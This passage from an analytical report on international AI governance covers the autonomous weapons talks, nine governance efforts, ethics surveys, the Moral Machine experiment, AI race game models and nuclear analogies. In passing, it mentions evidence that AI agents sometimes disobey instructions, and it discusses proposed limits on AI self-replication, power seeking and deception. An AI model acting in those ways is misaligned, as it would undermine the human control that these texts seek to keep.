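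Opposition to binding rules extended beyond Russia and the United States. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted them. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument". Yet both had been among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to the Guardian report in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). Some of the support for a treaty was evidently weaker than the counts of supporting states suggest.

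### Leaving the forum, as with landmines and cluster munitions

Løvold concludes that states serious about rules will have to make them outside the CCW. States have done this twice after disappointing results there. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened its protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October Canada invited willing governments to write a ban, which 122 states signed in Ottawa in December 1997. It entered into force in March 1999. In 2006 the CCW failed to agree on negotiating about cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Norway then started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. It entered into force in August 2010.

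Both treaties were negotiated quickly and set strict terms because the governments that opposed a ban had no veto. The parties to the mine treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Some states outside the treaty also changed their behaviour, perhaps because mines had become an embarrassment. The United States, for example, has used hardly any since 1991.

States can also get around a blocked consensus by going to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to three. Since 163 states voted in committee for negotiations on autonomous weapons, supporters could plausibly do something similar, although voting for a resolution is much easier than joining a treaty.

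They would lose coverage. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither the mine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Russia has used both weapons in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. The behaviour of states outside a treaty can also lead members to leave. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the mine treaty because they fear Russia, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty. 日本時事新聞 similarly argues that a protocol would bind Japan while weapons in neighbouring countries stayed unregulated.

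This would probably weaken a ban on autonomous weapons more than it weakened the earlier treaties. Mines and cluster munitions were old weapons that many armies could do without, whereas the major powers are now investing in autonomy. Breaches would also be harder to prove. An inspector can count the mines in a depot, but a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software. After an attack, outsiders often could not tell whether a person had chosen the target, so a government could more easily deny a breach and avoid the embarrassment.

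Staying in the CCW does not guarantee that a protocol will bind the major powers. The United States or Russia could spend two years weakening it and then decline to join. Staying makes sense if taking part in the drafting makes them more likely to accept the result, as they eventually did with blinding lasers. If the experts' report in 2028 recommends only voluntary norms, the case for leaving will be much stronger, but by then armies will have had two more years to build these weapons into their plans.

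## Where the texts agree and where they differ

The talks on autonomous weapons are the last of the nine efforts. In early December 2026 the nine stood as follows:

| Effort | On alignment | On ethics | Who accepted it | Legal form | Stage of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, G20 and G7 principles | People should be able to override, repair or retire misbehaving systems | Human rights, fairness, privacy, accountability | 47 adherents; G20 leaders welcomed a related text | Recommendation; voluntary code for companies | Reported on |
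| UNESCO's Recommendation | Some person or company always answers for a system | Human rights; no social scoring or mass surveillance | UNESCO's General Conference, then with 193 members | Recommendation | Adopted as principles; assessments on request |
| Engineering standards | No test of whether a system has the right goal | Procedures for turning values into requirements | Engineering associations and national standards bodies | Voluntary; one standard has legal effect in the EU | Outside the scale, since states do not sign up |
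| Council of Europe's treaty | Governments promote reliability "as appropriate" | Equality, privacy, remedies for human rights violations | At least 21 signatories; two ratifications | Framework convention | Signed as law |
| AI summits | "Human intent" in 2023, "misalignment" in 2024, nothing since | Human rights at Paris, but not at New Delhi | 28 countries in 2023, 90 in 2026 | Declarations | Adopted as principles |
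| Scientists' proposals | Limits on self-replication, power seeking and deception | Mostly bans on dangerous uses | Scientists and public figures, but no states | None | Proposed |
| UN General Assembly | Testing before use; nothing on losing control | Human rights, bias, privacy, human review | The 193-member Assembly, without a vote in 2024 | Resolutions | Adopted as principles |
| China's initiatives | AI "always remains under human control" | No bias; equal rights for all countries to develop AI | China (Initiative); 38 founding members (WAICO) | Policy statement; founding treaty | Proposed (Initiative); signed as law (WAICO) |
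| Autonomous weapons | Operators can stop weapons where feasible | People stay responsible; no agreed bans | The convention's 128 parties, by consensus | Guiding principles; an instrument of undecided status | Adopted as principles |

The texts largely agree on ethics: most oppose unfair treatment or keep a person responsible for what a machine does. They differ more on alignment, ranging from not addressing it to demanding permanent human control. The strongest wording is in non-binding texts, such as China's Initiative and the scientists' red lines, while the Council of Europe's treaty, which would bind governments, has some of the weakest.

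### Counting shared principles

To measure this agreement, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) recorded which ethical principles appeared in 84 guidelines from companies, governments, universities and campaign groups. None of the eleven principles they found appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in six.

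These counts probably overstate the agreement. Jobin and colleagues grouped related words, so "justice and fairness" includes equality, unbiased data, diversity, accessibility and the right to challenge a decision. A guideline that only promised unbiased data and one that only gave people a right of appeal would both count toward the 68.

In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) repeated the exercise with 200 documents. Team members divided up the sample, and one of them then reviewed all of it to keep the criteria consistent. They identified 17 principles and found that 98% of the documents relied on soft law. One principle grouped alignment with "human-centeredness", but they noted that guidelines often used it as a "catch-all" for anything people value.

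Both surveys are now mostly of historical interest. Nearly two thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, before chatbots and AI agents were in wide use. Corrêa and colleagues listed misaligned advanced AI among risks they considered "hypothetical or, at best, uncertain". The UN's scientific panel has since found growing evidence that AI agents sometimes disobey instructions.

The newest study, by Golpayegani and colleagues, covers far fewer texts (13), but all are official and one, the EU's AI Act, is binding law. They coded some texts by hand and used software to sort the sentences of all 13 into topics, and two of the researchers then labelled the topics. They found 100 topics in the EU texts and 58 in the others, with 26 in both. The two groups of texts therefore shared about a fifth of the 132 different topics, though this figure depends on how finely the software divided the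 subjects.

The study adds to the older surveys by showing which official texts resemble one another and how the EU's texts changed over time. The OECD, G20 and UN texts covered many of the same topics, while those from UNESCO and the Council of Europe paid more attention to vulnerable groups. The EU's early texts dealt with ethical principles and its later ones with risk categories and enforcement, so an agreed list of principles from 2019 is a poor guide to what EU officials now work on.

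### How one word covers several demands

Golpayegani and colleagues describe international bodies' use of terms such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI as "same terminology, different values". Topic counts alone could not establish this interpretation, but Jobin and colleagues had found much the same when they closely read the guidelines they studied. Under "transparency", some guidelines recommended that developers publish source code, while others recommended that they disclose how they use data or what a system cannot do. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions, whereas data protection offices and non-profits preferred audits. Guidelines on responsibility held developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible, and a few differed on whether an AI system could itself be accountable.

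Some principles also conflict in practice. Removing bias may require more data about people, while privacy requires giving people control over their data. A bank that doesn't record its applicants' ethnicity can't easily check whether its refusals fall mostly on one ethnic group. Guidelines that list both principles usually leave it unclear which should take priority.

Gabriel argues that it does no harm if governments support a principle for different religious or philosophical reasons, and that this may even make the agreement stronger. But if they disagree about what the principle means or whom it covers, engineers don't know what to build. His example is fairness, which might apply only to how a system treats people, or also to who ends up better off.

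### Fairness at the OECD, in Strasbourg and in Beijing

The OECD's Recommendation, the Council of Europe's treaty and China's Initiative all include some version of fairness, but they apply differently to a bank whose lending model gives lower scores to applicants from entire districts.

Under the OECD's Recommendation, the bank itself should respect non-discrimination and AI should help reduce inequality, so the Recommendation covers both of Gabriel's meanings, at least loosely. The Council of Europe's treaty puts the duty on the government, so whether the bank has to change anything depends on the country's laws and choices.

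China's Initiative also rejects ethnic bias, which seems to cover the bank's model, but much of it is about equality between countries. A government could obtain foreign lending software on the same terms as other countries and then use it to refuse loans to half a city. A diplomat mainly worried about export controls would still see the equal access as progress on fairness.

None of the three texts specifies how to measure fairness between applicants, and the choice of measure can determine whether a model counts as fair. Suppose 100 people from each of two ethnic groups apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay, and in group B, 60 would, perhaps because lenders have long offered group B worse terms. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve exactly those 140 people. It would refuse nobody who would have repaid, but it would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B.

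If a regulator requires equal approval rates and the bank sets both at 70%, the bank must refuse at least ten people in group A who would repay and lend to at least ten in group B who would default. As long as repayment rates differ between the groups, no model can approve both at the same rate without making mistakes. Two regulators could therefore require opposite designs and both truthfully say they were applying the principle of fairness.

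### The case for shared values

Defenders of universal standards can accept all this and still argue that there is a common core. As Gabriel summarises their view, most people agree in practice that everyone deserves some protection from violence, and perhaps also access to food, shelter, health care and education. Their reasons can differ. Some believe that human life is sacred, others see rights as a contract between citizens and the state, and others think rights reduce suffering. The philosopher John Rawls called such agreement an "overlapping consensus". Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, so a developer who built these rights into a system would not be imposing the morality of one culture.

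Gabriel finds human rights an attractive basis for AI alignment but sees a trade-off. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but leave many questions open, such as whom a bank should lend to. Rights to goods and services would give developers more guidance, but fewer people support them. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat people, and it is not obvious how to translate them into instructions for a machine.

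In the UNESCO negotiations, governments agreed on a right to equal treatment but not on whether to name sexual orientation and gender identity among the protected grounds.

### The Moral Machine experiment

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Visitors to a website decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups varied in nine ways, including age, sex, number, social status and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Visitors judged 13 cases per session, nearly all drawn from about 26 million possible combinations. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

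They then estimated how much each feature changed a character's chance of survival while the other features varied at random. Worldwide, visitors' strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being saved was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old, so in a straight choice between the two, the young survived about three times out of four (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49).

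The strength of these preferences varied by region. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, Awad and colleagues found three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe;
- an Eastern cluster, including Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, where the preference for the young was much weaker;
- a Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some countries under French influence, where people favoured the young and women more strongly and put less weight on saving humans over pets.

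People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

These clusters differ mainly in how strongly people hold a preference, though anyone who rejects universal values can still cite them as evidence. Among the nearly half a million participants who also answered questions about themselves, no personal characteristic, such as sex, income or religiosity, reversed any preference. Awad and colleagues call the disagreements substantial but think they "may not be fatal" to a common machine ethics.

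The experiment has limits that weaken both readings. Participants chose to visit the site, so they are not a representative sample of their countries. They also knew for certain who would die, which would be uncertain in a real crash. Their choices about car crashes are also weak evidence of how they would judge questions of privacy, lending or surveillance.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, raise the more basic objection that the site forced people to choose whom to kill. When they asked about general policy and added the option of treating both groups equally, most often people chose that option on seven of eight questions, all except whether to save more people or fewer. An international standard is a general policy, so their question is closer to what governments have to decide. Their results also fit the non-discrimination rules in the official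 texts much better than the site's do. But researchers would have to repeat the survey in far more countries to show that the preference for equal treatment is universal.

Even a worldwide preference would not settle what a standard should require. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out any distinction by age in such crashes, against one of the strongest preferences in the experiment. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reported that the most telling disagreements were between the public and experts, and quoted a researcher who objected that people put dogs before criminals. In an earlier series of studies, nearly 2,000 participants thought that a car should protect passengers and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put passengers first. Gabriel argues that studying people's choices alone cannot show what a machine ought to do. People could be mistaken, or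 could choose differently as customers than as citizens.

### Who wrote the guidelines

Critics of supposedly universal principles also object that rich countries wrote most of them. The United States and Britain accounted for 34 of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues found, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Corrêa and colleagues found a similar pattern in 200 documents, of which 58 came from the United States, 11 from China, one from India and one from Africa.

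Some of this imbalance comes from the method. Corrêa and colleagues could search only in languages they understood, and they counted guidelines, not laws or academic papers. They note that 17 of the African Union's 55 members had data protection and privacy laws, which their count excludes. Gabriel also complains that companies issued the largest share of the 84 guidelines, but companies issued only 19, against 18 from government agencies. Government agencies and international organisations together issued 26, while companies and industry alliances issued 23.

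Rich countries' influence shows in citations as well as in the number of documents. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?*, a study of Chinese academic writing, found 110 works that cited ethical guidelines. More than half of these cited European guidelines, 37 cited Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction, and 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government. Chinese scholars may have found the European arguments convincing, which would support the idea of shared values. They may also have cited them because Europeans had published first and in more detail. The citation counts don't show which explanation is right.

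The complaint about authorship applies less to the UNESCO and General Assembly texts, because African and South American governments had a vote on them, but approving a text is different from shaping it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* says common principles are legitimate only if people's right to speak about and influence them is recognised first. Only 70 countries joined the UNESCO consultations that settled most of the wording, so even the widest process fell some way short of that standard.

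### Can a fair procedure settle the dispute?

Gabriel, who wrote his paper at the AI company DeepMind, starts from the premise that people are free and equal. He considers three ways to find fair principles, and each can be tested against the international texts.

One approach to common standards is to look for an overlapping consensus that already exists. Gabriel thought in 2020 that it might be premature to talk of one, because such a consensus would have to include all cultures, give concrete guidance and keep its support once people had seen it in practice. Six years later, the texts still tend to fail at least one of these conditions. UNESCO's Recommendation covers nearly every country but doesn't define mass surveillance. The Seoul ministers' statement was quite concrete about misalignment, but governments left the subject out of the next two summit declarations.

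Another method is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Gabriel expects that they would want safe AI, some human control and perhaps special protection for the worst off. The method works well for the bank's original fault, since nobody who might live in a marked-down district would want the bank to refuse reliable borrowers because of their address.

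The veil works less well for choosing between the two measures of fairness. Equal approval rates would give ten more loans to people in group B who could not repay them, and deny loans to ten reliable borrowers in group A. Someone behind the veil might reject that and ask for better terms for group B instead, if bad terms caused the defaults. To decide, she would need to know why people default, which she cannot learn from behind the veil.

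The remaining method is to combine people's views by voting. Suppose three blocs of equal size rank three priorities for a global AI agreement:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Human rights | Safety | Access |
| B | Safety | Access | Human rights |
| C | Access | Human rights | Safety |

Two of the three blocs prefer human rights to safety, and majorities also prefer safety to access and access to human rights. Each priority loses to another, so the winner depends on the order of the votes and therefore on who sets the agenda. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the 18th century, and Gabriel accepts that no voting system entirely escapes such problems. He also leaves open whether individuals or states should vote. In the General Assembly, India and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one vote each, which treats states equally but gives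 each Indian far less weight.

Gabriel also starts from the premise that governing a territory does not in itself give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, and he would limit oppressive uses even where a society widely supports them. A government that shares the emphasis on sovereignty in China's Initiative could therefore object to his procedure before it produced any principles. Such a government might still accept a narrower agreement, for example on how banks should test lending models for bias, much as states with different political systems have accepted common technical standards.

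## Why proposals stopped short of binding rules

Of the nine efforts, only the Council of Europe's has produced a treaty with general duties about AI, and that treaty is not in force. Commentators usually give one of six explanations: a single state can block consensus, rival powers fear losing an advantage, governments exempt security uses, states disagree on whether rights or access comes first, states compete over which forum to use, or there is no agreed way to verify alignment. Each is true of at least one negotiation. Testing how much an explanation covers requires checking whether states agreed to binding rules where the obstacle it names was absent.

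### The consensus rule

If the veto were the main obstacle, talks that need consensus should fail and bodies that can vote should succeed. The talks on autonomous weapons fit this pattern well. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a draft protocol by 2028 on 23 October 2026, and that six days later 163 states in a General Assembly committee voted for negotiations. Five states voted against, so a two-thirds majority would have needed only 112 votes. In Geneva, where every party had to agree, Russia and the United States were able to stop the protocol.

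The UN General Assembly can adopt texts by vote, without needing consensus, yet it has produced nothing binding on AI. This is partly because its resolutions are legally only recommendations. But it can also adopt the text of a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty, and governments have not used it that way for AI.

Members of the OECD and UNESCO were able to agree by consensus mainly because the texts did not bind them. Consensus therefore seems to block an agreement only when the text would be binding and a state is determined to oppose it. The consensus rule explains why there is no protocol on autonomous weapons, but not why Russia and the United States don't want one. Removing the veto would change less than campaigners hope, because both governments could still refuse to ratify a strict protocol adopted by a majority.

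### Security, priorities and forums

Governments may have resisted binding rules mainly to protect their military and intelligence services. If so, they would probably accept binding rules that exempt those services. The Council of Europe's treaty is consistent with this explanation, because it excludes defence, makes allowances for national security and attracted at least 21 signatures. So is the failure of the UN talks on autonomous weapons to produce a treaty mandate, since a treaty about weapons cannot exempt the military. At those talks, Russia cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

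Security interests explain what a text covers much better than they explain its legal form. The General Assembly's 2024 resolutions cover only civilian AI, yet they are not binding. States have also accepted binding limits on weapons before, including blinding lasers.

Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the dispute over rights and access partly to different approaches to the internet, which were "market-driven" in the United States, "rights-driven" in the EU and "state-driven" in China. It adds that policy discussions in the Global South have tended to focus more on AI's opportunities for development than on its dangers. If these differences were decisive, like-minded states should be able to agree on binding rules while larger groups fail. The Council of Europe's treaty and the lack of common ground at the UN's Geneva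 Dialogue roughly fit that pattern.

The talks on autonomous weapons did not divide states by wealth or by philosophy of rights. Rich and poor countries voted together for negotiations, and the two main opponents, the United States and Russia, have very different philosophies of rights.

Different priorities can make a bargain easier, because each side can give up something it values less. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, which tries to arrange such a trade. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stayed out. A country that mainly wants computing power would then have a reason to accept safety rules. But it might also see the plan as blackmail, since China and many developing countries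 already object to exclusive clubs.

Competition between forums is the weakest of the six explanations. Governments that dislike one institution can turn to another or found their own, which is known as forum shopping. The Carnegie Endowment warns that this is particularly common between strategic rivals and can undermine wider cooperation. American resistance to UN governance and China's founding of WAICO look like examples. But if rival forums were the main problem, a single forum that included nearly all the important states should do better. The weapons talks have had such a forum since 2014, with the United States, Russia and China all taking part, and have still not produced binding rules. The landmine ban, by contrast, exists because governments left that same forum.

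### The race as a game

Fear of losing an advantage fits more of the record. If it were the main obstacle, the leading powers would resist any limit on what they can build and accept promises that demand little of them, which is largely what they have done. None of the texts that states adopted limits the development of frontier AI, and ABC News attributes both Russia's obstruction at the weapons talks and the American position to a wish for a "freer hand".

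A small game shows why both sides can behave this way even if both would prefer an agreement. Suppose states A and B each build frontier AI, and each can either restrain itself by keeping to a common safety limit or race. The payoffs below, with A's first, are invented and show only how much each state likes each outcome.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
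| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two states, A and B, can each race to develop AI or show restraint. If B shows restraint, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraint. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) proves that mutual racing is the only stable outcome of a single round whenever each side does better by racing regardless of the other's choice and both would be better off under mutual restraint. A declaration doesn't change these payoffs, so a state can sign one and keep racing.

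A shared view of the danger changes the payoffs. Suppose both governments come to believe that racing could end in a loss of control that would hurt everyone, and that each state's expected loss is 1.5 points whether one of them races or both do.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, −1.5 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Now A prefers to restrain if B does (3 against 2.5), but still prefers to race if B races (−0.5 against −1.5). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so what each side does depends on how far it trusts the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) and racing is worth 2.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*). Restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds, and inspectors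 could give each side good reason to be that confident in the other.

The result depends heavily on the size of the danger. If the expected loss is below 1, racing alone yields more than 3 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. If a second racer added more than 1 to the loss, each state would do better to stop even if the other raced. Both states also have to believe in the danger. If only A believes in it, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race as well.

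Better safety methods can undermine an agreement. If they cut the expected loss from 1.5 to 0.8, racing alone becomes worth 3.2, and a state that would have kept to the agreement is tempted to break it. Stafford and colleagues, whose model Hatz reviews, also find that investment in safety can sometimes increase the risk by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner. They find that the danger is particularly high when competitors are closely matched.

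Verification can help even in the first game, where neither side fears a disaster. Suppose A and B agree to show restraint, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough for the other state to start racing again. A cheat who is caught gets 1 and one who isn't gets 4, so cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, which is more than cheating is worth once *q* is above one third. Inspectors could therefore miss more than half of all cheats and still make cheating the worse choice.

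Repeating the game can also sustain restraint. If states discover every breach after one round and then stop cooperating for good, restraint holds as long as each state values the next round at least a third as much as the current one. Both results assume that states have time to respond. A government has little reason to care about the next round if it expects AI to improve itself so fast that cheating for one round would secure a permanent lead.

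It is hard to tell which game the United States and China are playing, but their leaders have begun to talk as if they saw a common danger. In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, planned to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two presidents also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

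On 20 November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That night in Geneva, American and Russian resistance kept any promise of binding rules on autonomous weapons out of the final text. The two events conflict less than they seem to. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work, and that Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies at the same time. The agreement does little to raise *p* because nobody can check whether either side is keeping it.

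Dasdan judges AI less favourable for coordination than the successful arms control cases on most of eight dimensions, and his "Tragedy Index" ranks the governance of transformative AI as a harder problem than climate change or nuclear weapons. He calls the index heuristic, and it combines his own ratings of each case. The mathematics of his prisoner's dilemma model is much more rigorous, and proof-checking software has confirmed it. But he says the model fits AI development only if the real payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, which no proof can establish.

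Two mundane reasons probably explain the slow ratification of the Council of Europe's treaty better than the AI race does. The EU decided that its 27 members should not join individually, and the remaining governments gain little from hurrying to ratify duties that their existing laws may already cover. Norway and Switzerland have not ratified either, though they are not competing for the lead in frontier AI and the treaty would not slow them down if they were. The other five explanations don't help much, because negotiators had already finished a text, dealt with security and agreed on rights as the basis.

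### No agreed measure of alignment

No test can yet certify a model as safe, so a government could hardly promise that its companies' models would pass one. If this were the main obstacle to binding rules, states would bind themselves first on matters that outsiders can check, and last on alignment. Only the second part of this prediction is right, as the strictest wording on human control is in texts that bind nobody.

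The difficulty of verifying compliance only partly explains the lack of binding rules. An inspector could easily check whether a developer has published a safety framework or registered a large training run, yet no treaty requires either. States have also accepted binding rules that they had no means of checking. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union secretly violated it for years, so states' willingness to sign such a treaty does not mean they will comply with it.

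This suggests that the missing measure matters most between the United States and China, because rivals in a race each need to know that the other has stopped. Governments that trust one another can accept a vague duty, as they do in many human rights treaties. The missing measure also matters much less for a rule against discrimination in lending.

### What nuclear safeguards had that AI lacks

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case of a dangerous technology coming under binding international checks, but the first attempt failed. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe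 also blame Cold War tensions, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons came 22 years later, in 1968. By then each superpower could destroy the other, and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Countries that joined without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts and use seals and cameras to detect any missing material. The agency was already about a decade old, so its existing inspectors could take on the new work.

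Mutual vulnerability gave states a shared view of the danger, and safeguards made cheating more likely to be caught. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding of what stability would mean and why collective restraint would benefit them.

The 1968 treaty has a large flaw as a model for frontier AI because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and imposed inspections mainly on everyone else. With AI, restraint matters most in the leading countries. A copy of the treaty would let the United States and China continue while holding the others back, which is roughly what critics in the Global South fear. Arms control between the superpowers is a closer precedent. Hickey concludes from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 that inspectors have to be able to distinguish permitted systems from restricted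 ones. This is difficult with AI because the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon.

AI would also be harder to inspect than nuclear material. Uranium is physical and radioactive, while anyone who steals a trained model can make unlimited copies. Private companies lead the work on AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear weapons from early on. No event has yet shown governments the danger of AI as clearly as Hiroshima showed them the danger of nuclear weapons, although the attack on Hugging Face gave them a small example.

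Baker, another researcher in Hatz's review, is more hopeful. He argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments developed the methods in advance. This is plausible for measuring how much computation a country uses, but not for verifying alignment, which would require inspectors to judge an AI system's goals rather than check for missing material, as nuclear inspectors do.

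Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where it fails, partly because it warns people what not to try. The Baruch Plan is a good example. The United States is far ahead in computing power, so a treaty that froze everyone at today's level would look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to Moscow. (The review collects the lessons that researchers have drawn and does not test whether they are right, and it covers only work in English.)

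### The case for soft law

Some researchers would dispute that the proposals have stalled. The Carnegie Endowment argued in March 2024 that treaties would be "impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term". It expected progress to begin with non-binding agreements and norms, which international organisations could gradually build into their work. That forecast has held up well so far. Non-binding agreements have also shaped binding law at least once, when EU legislators adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system.

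An early treaty could also have made bad rules hard to change. A treaty written in 2019 might have used the OECD's definition of an AI system from that year, which arguably left out goals that a system picks up in training. Under an amendment rule like the Council of Europe's, the OECD's 2023 correction would have entered the treaty only if every party accepted it. If each of 40 parties had a 98% chance of accepting it, independently of the others, the chance that all 40 would accept it would be about 45%.

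Supporters of a treaty can answer that this is a reason to write a better amendment rule rather than go without a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the result binds all of them. Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty on AI would have states meet at least once a year to review its threshold for computing power, and Heim and Koessler want such thresholds reviewed as often as every couple of months, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

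Trager and colleagues propose an option between a declaration and a treaty, in which an international organisation would certify whether states enforce common standards. To keep its certificate, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Even governments that had never agreed to the standards could then lose trade by ignoring them, but this depends on large markets joining early.

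The strength of the case for soft law depends on what the rule is for. The case is fairly strong for rules against banks refusing people because of their postcode. The bank, the applicant and the regulator are usually in the same country, so a government can forbid the practice without waiting for other states. An international text helps mainly by giving the government tested wording to copy.

The case for relying on national law and soft law is much weaker for frontier AI. In simple game models of an AI race, a government that restrains its own developers while its rival does not gets the worst result, so good national law does not solve the problem. Soft law does not reliably become binding over time either. The AI summits dropped misalignment after Seoul, and the 2019 principles on autonomous weapons have not become law.

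Soft law can still make binding limits easier to agree on if it changes what governments believe about the danger or how well they can check one another. The UN's scientific panel helps with the first, and joint tests by national AI institutes could help with the second. The worry about fixing poor rules too early hardly applies to this work. Washington and Beijing could develop and test methods for inspecting data centres before agreeing on any limit, and most of those methods would still be useful if the limit later had to change.
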